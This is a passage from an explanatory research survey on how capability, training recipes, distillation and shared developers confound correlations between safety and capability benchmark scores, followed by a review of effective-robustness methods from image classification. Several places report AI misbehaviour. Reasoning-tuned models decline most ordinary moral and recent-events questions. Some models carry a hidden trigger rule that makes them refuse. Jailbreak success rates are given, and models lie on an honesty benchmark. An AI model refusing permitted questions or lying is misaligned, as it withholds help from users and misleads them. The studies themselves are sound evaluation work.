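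They then repeated this stage on the 8-billion-parameter model, removing one data source at a time. The table also includes a model trained on data from the previous release, Tülu 2. The safety score is an average over six tests. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

| Fine-tuning data | Safety | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 14.0 |
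| Tülu 3 | 93.1 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 |
| Tülu 3 without safety data | 74.7 | 45.5 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 |
| Tülu 3 without mathematics data | 93.5 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 |
| Tülu 3 without WildChat | 95.2 | 45.2 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 31.8 |

Safety and mathematics scores both improved greatly from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3 because Ai2 added training data for both. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and left the mathematics score about the same, while removing the mathematics data lowered the mathematics score with little effect on safety, so the joint improvement doesn't show that better reasoning makes models safer.

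Removing the safety data also had little effect on truthfulness. The TruthfulQA score fell by 1.3 points, which could easily be noise between training runs. This is some evidence that learning to refuse does not directly make a model answer more truthfully, at least at this stage of training.

The second stage of the recipe, preference tuning, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated four answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Lambert and colleagues averaged each answer's four ratings, took the answer with the highest average as the better one, and picked the worse one at random from those with lower averages. Each label therefore reflects several properties, so training on the same data can make a model both more truthful and more helpful even if neither property promotes the other.

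After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 56.1, and its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies, rose from 12.4 to 33.5. But its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores changed in the same directions. Safety was not one of the four qualities GPT-4o rated, which may be why it declined. So one training stage can make truthfulness appear positively linked to helpfulness and negatively linked to safety, depending on which qualities the labels cover.

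Developers who use different judges may still produce models with similar strengths and weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, Lambert and colleagues had five language models from OpenAI and Meta rate the same answers. The models trained on these ratings scored between 55.4 and 56.1 on TruthfulQA and between 61.6 and 62.8 on safety.

Ai2's OLMo 3 models also show how much the recipe matters, because many versions start from the same 7-billion-parameter base. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) measured how often each version gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The base model's rate of 39.0% fell after either kind of fine-tuning, to 3.0% with supervised fine-tuning for ordinary instructions and to 8.9% with fine-tuning for long reasoning. Preference tuning then made the models less safe in both cases, as it had in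 Tülu 3.

Other versions skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. Their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3%, for the one trained to follow instructions, to 55.7%, for the one with general training. Because these versions share the same base model, size and pretraining can't explain the 45-point gap. Their training differed in several ways, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gaps to any single difference.

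*Follow the Gradient* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by changing only which examples remain in the training data. It tests a filtered version of the Tülu data on four small models. For one Qwen model, filtering reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 47.7% to 37.0%, while removing examples at random resulted in a rate of 52.0%. The filtered model's score on a harder version of MMLU was no lower than before. Data choices can therefore change jailbreak robustness without a matching change in capability.

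### Distillation and shared data

Recipes also connect models from different developers. Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe starts with a base model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated many of the recipe's example answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated solutions to some of its programming problems.

A model trained on another model's outputs can inherit several properties at once. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) represents this mathematically, with the student model inheriting both its teacher's reliability on ordinary questions and its teacher's policy on risky ones. If the teacher is good at recognising hazards, the student can do better on both. Across students of good and bad teachers, reliability and safety would then correlate because of differences between the teachers.

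A shared teacher model is a plausible source of correlated scores, but it doesn't guarantee them. Students inherit some behaviours more readily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up their teachers' benchmark-related behaviour even from sequences of numbers the teachers had generated, but inherited little of a hidden rule that made the teachers refuse whenever a trigger appeared. They could inherit much more of the rule when they learned from the teachers' full output probabilities. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that developers can distil refusal from a safe model, but also cites cases where a safe teacher produced a less safe student.

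A shared defect can also produce the correlation. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning raised refusals of ordinary questions about right and wrong from 0.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7%. The fine-tuned models also declined more than 70% of questions about recent events and answered almost none correctly. A benchmark table would show moral judgement and out-of-distribution robustness falling sharply together, largely because the models had learned to decline questions, not because worse moral judgement had reduced their robustness.

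### Training for the benchmark, and release date

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose training recipes. Ai2 chose the preference data for Tülu 3 partly by the average score on a set of benchmarks that covered mathematics, coding, TruthfulQA and the six safety tests. Selecting this way favours recipes that do fairly well on all the benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues held out a second set to check whether they had tailored the recipe too closely to the first, but it had no safety tests.

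Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a related practice. Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of question a benchmark asks, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to its pretraining data. Unlike training on the benchmark's own questions, it isn't cheating. They compared 56 base models with the equation

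$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $c_e$ is the level of (log) compute at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

The newer models' advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data, and the advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks. They also created a similar advantage among the older models by fine-tuning only some of them, which gave those models a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the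 questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

Release date therefore stood in for a change in training practice, and it could do the same in comparisons of safety scores. If newer models have had more practice with multiple-choice questions, they may score higher on both TruthfulQA and a test of moral judgement, even if they are no more truthful or ethical in conversation.

The remedy is harder to apply to safety. Giving every model the same practice with multiple-choice questions removes an advantage that has little to do with knowledge, but giving them all the same refusal training would remove much of the difference that a refusal benchmark is supposed to measure. The comparison would then show which models learn to refuse most easily, rather than which ones their developers had made safe.

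### Epoch AI's second component

The second component in Epoch AI's principal component analysis also provides evidence that developers' priorities affect benchmark scores. It had positive weights for tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. However, it was only borderline significant compared with components from random data of the same shape.

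The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" and connects it with Anthropic's focus on agents that write software. The method may exaggerate the pattern a little, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which for a Claude model could often be other Claude models.

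None of the benchmarks with large weights on this component measures safety, so the component is only indirect evidence about safety scores. It is mainly relevant to Epoch AI's distinction between a "deep" world, where one ability governs many skills, and a "contingent" world, where developers must work on each skill separately. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent description, while early language models fit the deep one because learning to predict text made them better at many language tasks at once.

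If general ability itself explains the links, safety scores that depend on it would rise together even if nobody worked on them. They should also remain correlated on new tests that no developer has prepared for, and among developers with very different priorities. If developers' choices explain the links, each score rises because someone invested in it, and the correlation could disappear if a large developer stopped funding one of the properties. The capability score would then also partly measure how much a developer spends on everything, so controlling for it would remove some of the budget's influence as well.

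Epoch AI suggests testing the distinction with a benchmark for something unusual, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. The Tülu 3 experiments support the contingent explanation for refusal and, to some extent, for mathematics, because removing one kind of data mostly affected one kind of score. But these experiments only concern fine-tuning, and general ability could still come from pretraining, which every version of the 8-billion-parameter model shared.

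### Why related models are not independent data points

If developers' choices affect several scores, models from one developer will tend to resemble one another. A correlation across models then rests on less evidence than the number of models suggests. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models, five from each of four developers, and finds these averages:

| Developer | Truthfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
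| A | 50 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 70 |

Suppose also that each developer's models score within two points of its averages, and that the two scores are unrelated within each developer. Across all 20 models, the correlation can still be about 0.59. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.82, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

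But almost all the variation is between the four developers. Their averages correlate 0.60, and with four data points a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, arises by chance 40% of the time. The confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.99, so it doesn't establish whether the correlation is positive or negative. Testing 25 models from each developer would make the interval calculated across individual models much narrower, but the sample would still contain only four developers.

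Real models are less alike than this. If each developer contributes $m$ of the $n$ models, and the shares of variance that lie between developers are $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ for the two scores, the effective number of independent models is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_A\rho_B}$$

With 80% of the variance between developers for both scores, the 20 models count as about 5.6.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed for this by treating each model family as one group when they calculated standard errors, but that method works poorly with only four groups. Another option is a regression with a separate baseline for each developer (fixed effects), which compares only models from the same developer. Accounting for the developer matters in practice because Wang and colleagues found clear differences in agent safety between developers even after adjusting for capability.

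Similarity between models of the same family doesn't seem to create the general factor itself. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reduced a set of 148 leading models to 96 by keeping only the best model of each family, and the effective number of dimensions in their scores fell from 4.80 to 4.33. If near-duplicates had made the benchmarks look more alike than they are, removing them should have raised that number.

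### Whether related models fail together

Shared recipes should also make models fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. A shared developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture by 7.6.

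Accuracy also mattered, and on a second leaderboard it mattered far more. There, a shared developer raised agreement by 2.2 points. According to the regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. This counts against a simple version of the recipe view, because capable models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them, though they may still have learned from similar data.

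More recent work compares how models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models from 20 providers, measuring how well pairs of their replies to open-ended prompts could be compressed together. Replies with similar structure compress better together. Pairs of models whose replies differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou suspect that common training data and distillation have made models alike, but their measure can't identify the source of the similarity.

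Evidence that shared training leads to shared safety failures is mixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that jailbreak failures correlated more closely between "twin" models than between models that only shared a recipe. Changing the safety data also changed how vulnerable the models were. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), by contrast, weaknesses overlapped most between two models from different developers, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Their overlap was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while three Claude models overlapped with one another by only 0.48 to 0.55.

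Models from different developers aren't fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Counting the 20 models in the example as four independent data points may therefore still overstate the amount of independent evidence.

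### What the recipe view does not explain

Some of the correlations exist before post-training begins. In the 2024 safetywashing study, resistance to jailbreaks and to sycophancy both fell as capability rose, even among base models. These models have had no separate safety training, so preference data and refusal training can't have caused this pattern. However, the boundary between pretraining and post-training is no longer sharp, because some developers now include instruction data in pretraining.

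Models that share a recipe but differ in size also count against the recipe view. The final 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models had nearly the same post-training, but the larger scored 67.6 on TruthfulQA and the smaller 55.0. Size therefore mattered a great deal for truthfulness, at least on this test. It mattered less for safety, where the larger model scored 88.3 and the smaller 85.5. Similarly, after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models the same practice, compute and the allowance for release date explained more of the variation in scores than before, reaching 99% for MMLU and 96% for GSM8K.

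Pretraining also seems to follow a similar course across models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that different models reach 80% accuracy on simple tasks in much the same order. The order is much less consistent when each model's progress is measured against its own best performance, so part of the agreement may reflect how hard the tasks are.

A defender of the recipe view could reasonably count pretraining data as part of the recipe. But this makes the view hard to distinguish from the claim that capability is the common cause, because more and better pretraining data is one of the main ways to make a model more capable. The two explanations make different predictions mainly about post-training, where a developer can change the safety data without changing the base model.

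## Measuring robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Researchers who study image classifiers have the most developed method for separating a safety property, out-of-distribution robustness, from general performance. An example is robustness to a shift from one hospital's tissue slides to another's. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. Researchers therefore predict a classifier's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones, and count only the difference from that prediction as robustness.

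Ordinary accuracy plays the same role here as the capability score does for language models. Because accuracy is easier to measure and image classifiers take little enough compute to train by the thousand, researchers have been able to examine the method's weaknesses closely.

### Accuracy on the line

The prediction works because the two accuracies often have a very regular relationship. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared them for more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They converted each model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and plotted one against the other. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a gain of one percentage point is a larger step near 100%, where it is harder to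 achieve.

The points fell close to a straight line for many kinds of shift. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, also a new test set of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
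| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Photographs from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Photographs from cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On most of these tests, every model lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. When Miller and colleagues varied a model's size, regularisation, training duration or number of training images, the model moved along the line.

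They also give a simple mathematical model in which such a line arises. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose examples form round clouds of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, and $\theta$ is the list of weights, scaled to length 1. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and adds $c$ times a random direction $\Delta$ to $\mu$. On the probit scale, the shifted accuracy is then

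$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + \frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, an ordinary accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with the random direction. When there are many features, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term is close to zero and all the classifiers lie near the line.

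This also suggests how a classifier could deviate from the line. An attacker who knows the weights can choose $\Delta$ to work against them, and pretraining data that contain information about $\Delta$ can help a classifier handle the shift. In both cases, the second term may be far from zero.

The linear relationship doesn't hold for some real shifts. Camelyon17 tests tumour detection on tissue slides from several hospitals. Among models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Random noise in CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. The mathematical model predicts a good fit only if the shift preserves the pattern of correlations between features. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of correlations as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

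### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already turned the regularity into a measure. They call a model's accuracy beyond the baseline its effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the ordinary accuracy of model $f$, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on shifted data, and the baseline $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected from the ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline as a straight line on the logit scale, which uses the log odds of a right answer and behaves much like the probit scale.

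In their example, model A is right on 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones, and model B on 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly better on shifted images, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while model A loses only 5. To calculate effective robustness, suppose the shift halves a standard model's odds of a right answer. Model A's odds on ordinary images are 4 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 2 to 1 on shifted images, or 66.7%. Model B's odds on ordinary images are 9 to 1, so its predicted odds are 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

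| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

Effective robustness alone can make a harmful change look good. Suppose a developer produced model A by applying a robustness method to a standard model with 90% ordinary accuracy. The standard model lies on the baseline, so it classified 81.8% of shifted images correctly. The method raised effective robustness by 8.3 points, but model A makes more mistakes than the standard model on both ordinary and shifted images.

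Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

In the example, it is 75 − 81.8 = −6.8 points. Relative robustness isn't enough alone either, because anything that raises ordinary accuracy will usually raise it too. A useful robustness method should improve both measures. They are connected by a simple identity:

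$$\tau(f') = \left[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\right] + \left[\beta(\text{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))\right]$$

The first bracket is the gain in effective robustness, and the second is the gain or loss expected from the change in ordinary accuracy. For model A, these are +8.3 and −15.1 points.

Effective robustness is a residual, like those in a partial correlation, but Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline only to standard models, which had no special robustness training and no data beyond the usual ImageNet training set. Including the robust models would have pulled the baseline towards them and made their effective robustness look smaller.

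*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses a standard partial correlation for a similar purpose. Larger image classifiers in its comparison lost less accuracy under a range of shifts. But within one family, model size had a partial correlation of −0.36 with shifted accuracy after adjusting for ordinary accuracy. The larger models did better because they were more accurate overall, and their size gave no further advantage.

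### Which methods beat the baseline

Taori and colleagues applied their measures to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which were trained or designed to be more robust. They focused on natural shifts, where the test images are unaltered photographs or video frames, because most earlier research had used artificial changes such as noise and blur.

Most robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2, most of the models that beat the baseline were trained on much larger and more varied datasets, and their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the baseline, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points above it. One of the most accurate models, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points under the shift, compared with the 8.6 the baseline predicted.

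More data did not always help. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, and on fewer classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Where more data did help, its variety is a more likely explanation than its amount, though the experiments with reduced versions of ImageNet couldn't show the effect of larger datasets.

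Adversarial training had a more complicated effect. In one test, the ordinary score was accuracy on a single frame of a video, and the shifted score counted an answer as correct only if the model also classified the hardest nearby frame correctly. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to people, but classifiers often give different answers for them. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test.

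Relative robustness was less encouraging. It averaged −8.5 points for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, so the original network still did better on the difficult frames. Effective robustness for these versions was 4.3 points; the 6.7 average covers several architectures. By the identity above, the loss of ordinary accuracy must have lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by roughly 13 points, about three times what the added robustness gained.

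The balance was better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7. So adversarial training can help with a natural shift, but the benefit depends heavily on the kind of shift.

### Whether one kind of robustness predicts another

Taori and colleagues also measured how different kinds of robustness were correlated after adjusting each for ordinary accuracy. This is similar to asking whether safety properties are still correlated after adjusting for general capability. For these correlations, they used only models with robustness training or extra data, not the standard models.

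| Effective robustness to | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | Neighbouring video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks (average) | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.84 |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions (average) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Resistance to attacks correlated strongly with consistency between video frames (0.84) but hardly at all with performance on a new set of photographs. This makes sense because attacks and neighbouring frames both involve changes that people barely notice. Adversarially trained models did well on both attack resistance and frame consistency, so the 0.84 probably reflects the difference between them and all the other models more than a smooth relationship.

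Gu and colleagues had earlier reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on videos and robustness to changes in brightness, hue and saturation. In Taori and colleagues' data, the corresponding correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.5. One likely reason is that Gu and colleagues, unlike Taori and colleagues, did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, and higher accuracy raises both robustness scores. The two studies also prepared their videos differently, which may explain part of the gap.

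A direct intervention supports the lower figures. Taori and colleagues' collection included a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. Such images reduced its accuracy by only 1%, compared with 12% for a network without this training. If robustness to colour changes caused robustness on videos, the first network should also have lost much less accuracy on videos, but it lost 18% and the other lost 19%.

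### When models have different training data

The baseline depends on the models' training data. This became important with CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images from the web with their captions, which lets it classify images without training on ImageNet. The original CLIP models lost only about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lose 12.

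Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, including its captions, training objective and data. To separate these, they found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained models on the same images with either captions or class labels. The models trained with captions followed roughly the same line as the others. They also trained models on a large set of captioned web images, using a simpler method than CLIP's that only searched the captions for class names. The results were similar to CLIP's. They conclude that the more varied images made CLIP robust, and that language helped mainly by making such images usable without hand-made labels.

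But ImageNet accuracy may be the wrong baseline for judging the robustness of a model that never trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. On the same shifted test, the YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC.

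The reason is that each group does worse on the other group's ordinary test. A lower ordinary score lowers the prediction for shifted data, which makes the actual result look better. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each source of training data:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

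This replaces the line with a plane. The table shows the effect on 14 CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images.

| Shifted test set | Effective robustness, ImageNet baseline only | Effective robustness, both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
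| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Shi and colleagues fitted the plane partly to these same models, which helps bring their average close to zero. The result held up fairly well for larger LAION models not used in the fit. Average effective robustness for those models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on renditions.

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Varied data clearly made CLIP models better at handling unusual images. Whether this counts as robustness depends on whether accuracy on LAION images is a confounder or a mediator. Adjusting for this accuracy is right if it only reflects familiarity with that kind of photograph, but if models become robust by learning from varied images, the adjustment removes the effect that Fang and colleagues found.

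CLIP may also have seen images like the shifted test images during training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes most of CLIP's success with sketches and renditions to the presence of such images in its training data. An earlier study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removed the training images most similar to the test sets and found no significant loss in performance. These findings are compatible if many less similar sketches remained after the removal, because CLIP could then have learned from those sketches without near-copies of the test images.

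Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing every model's training data, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep their data secret. It also takes a lot of work when there are many data sources, because each source needs its own test set and increases the number of models needed to fit the baseline.

### When higher accuracy goes with lower robustness

A baseline that slopes upwards can hide cases where better ordinary accuracy goes with worse performance under a shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to the Camelyon17 tissue slides with ten versions of one network that differed only in their random starting points. They retrained the last layer of each version for between one and ten passes through the data. Within most versions, the retrained networks that did better on slides from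 familiar hospitals did worse on slides from the new one.

The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten versions and kept only the networks with ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs by choosing their models this way. They also found inverse relations to some extent in four of five other datasets. The choice of models mattered in the safetywashing study too, where changing the sample could change the sign of a correlation.

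Errors in the training labels are one possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the right answer. With correct labels, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together. After they added random errors to the labels at a rate of 0.5, the correlation became negative among networks that had memorised the whole training set, and weakened but stayed positive among the rest. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features unrelated to the right answer, and those features may change under the shift. An error rate this high is unusual, but in a simpler simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised ordinary accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

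The relationship with accuracy can also be nonlinear. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines how well 56 image classifiers support detection of images outside their training distribution. Detection improved with ordinary accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, then got worse as accuracy rose further. A linear baseline would make models in the middle of the accuracy range look unusually good at detection and the most accurate ones look unusually bad.

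Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that models' accuracy on a test set can have a strong positive correlation with their ordinary accuracy even when the correlation is negative on some subsets of that test set. They recorded which test examples each model classified correctly, then weighted the examples to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible. A penalty kept the selection at a chosen size.

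The most striking case was a test set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not trained on. On the full set, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. On a selection of 55,000 of the X-rays (77%), it was −0.60. In a dataset of online comments, the correlation was negative on a selection of nearly half the examples. In a set of sketches, the largest selection with a negative correlation contained only 6% of the examples.

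Most of a test set can go against the overall trend. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model has higher ordinary accuracy than the old one it replaces.

| Part of the shifted test set | Share of examples | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | 77% | 70% | 68% |
| Other examples | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| All examples | 100% | 65.4% | 70.8% |

The new model is 5.4 points better overall but worse on more than three quarters of the examples. If the baseline predicts 70.8%, the new model's effective robustness is zero, and a hospital whose patients mostly resemble the selected group would get no warning from that figure.

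A search for examples with a negative correlation tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked their selections on models they hadn't used in the search. The correlations remained negative, even when the two groups of models had entirely different architectures. Random selections of the same size kept the positive correlation. Wrong labels in the test set could also produce a negative correlation, since a better model would disagree with them more often. But the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that wrong labels and general difficulty aren't the main cause.

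The pattern did not appear among vision-language models that were not trained on these datasets. Their correlations on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This fits the idea that the other models had learned misleading shortcuts from their shared training data. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take it as evidence that vision-language models avoid shortcuts, partly because the test images may have been in these models' pretraining data.

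### Whether generalisation on one test carries over to others

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) applied the adjustment to language models. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. While each model trained on at most 128 examples from one dataset, they repeatedly tested it on that dataset and seven others.

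The largest OPT model, trained on one of the two datasets, beat the other models on most of the tests, which suggested that good generalisation on one test carries over to others. But model size and accuracy on the training task could also explain this result. Boglioni and colleagues therefore compared versions of the same model saved at successive points in fine-tuning, which keeps size fixed. They then calculated the partial correlation between each pair of the other tests, using a flexible curve to adjust for accuracy on the training task.

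They found no consistent pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models and did not clearly depend on the models' training dataset. Fitting a straight line instead of the flexible curve made little difference.

Some of this inconsistency may come from tests on which the models had learned almost nothing. On two of the seven tests, the OPT models scored between about 46% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Residuals from such scores are mostly noise, so they can't correlate reliably with anything. The comparison also covers only one type of task. It tracks each model through its own fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a model that beats the baseline on one test, when compared with other models, would also beat it on the rest.

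## Controlling for capability when comparing safety scores

For image classifiers, accuracy on standard test images predicts accuracy on images from a shifted distribution well enough to serve as a baseline. No single test predicts refusal, honesty or bias in language models as well, so researchers rely on a capability score or a broad benchmark such as MMLU. They can statistically adjust safety scores for capability, compare models of nearly equal capability, or design safety tests that models can't pass through capability alone.

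### Residuals, ranks and matched models

The simplest adjustment is to fit a line that predicts safety scores from capability scores and use each model's residual, as effective robustness does for image classifiers. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to classifiers without robustness training, so the residuals showed what that training added. A similar baseline is hard to get for chat models because nearly all of them have had some safety training, and base models, which mostly haven't, often can't follow the test's instructions. A line fitted to chat models therefore predicts the score of a model with typical safety training for its capability, so a developer's safety work may still have had an effect even if the residual is zero.

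Adjusting for capability can also remove differences caused by safety training. Suppose a refusal score depends entirely on the amount of safety training, but developers of more capable models do more of it, so that training and capability correlate at 0.6. The adjustment then removes 36% of the variance in refusal scores (0.6 squared), even though capability has no effect on them.

A partial rank correlation applies the partial correlation formula to rank correlations instead of ordinary ones. It gives less weight to extreme models and can handle scores that level off as capability rises. But it adjusts only for what the capability score measures, so it doesn't remove the influence of a shared training recipe.

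Matching avoids assumptions about the shape of the relationship by comparing models of nearly equal capability. In the MASK honesty benchmark of Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, five models had accurate beliefs in 71% to 73% of cases:

| Model | Accurate | Lied | Honest | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 28.0% | 21.6% | 56% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 72.8% | 35.6% | 27.9% | 56% |
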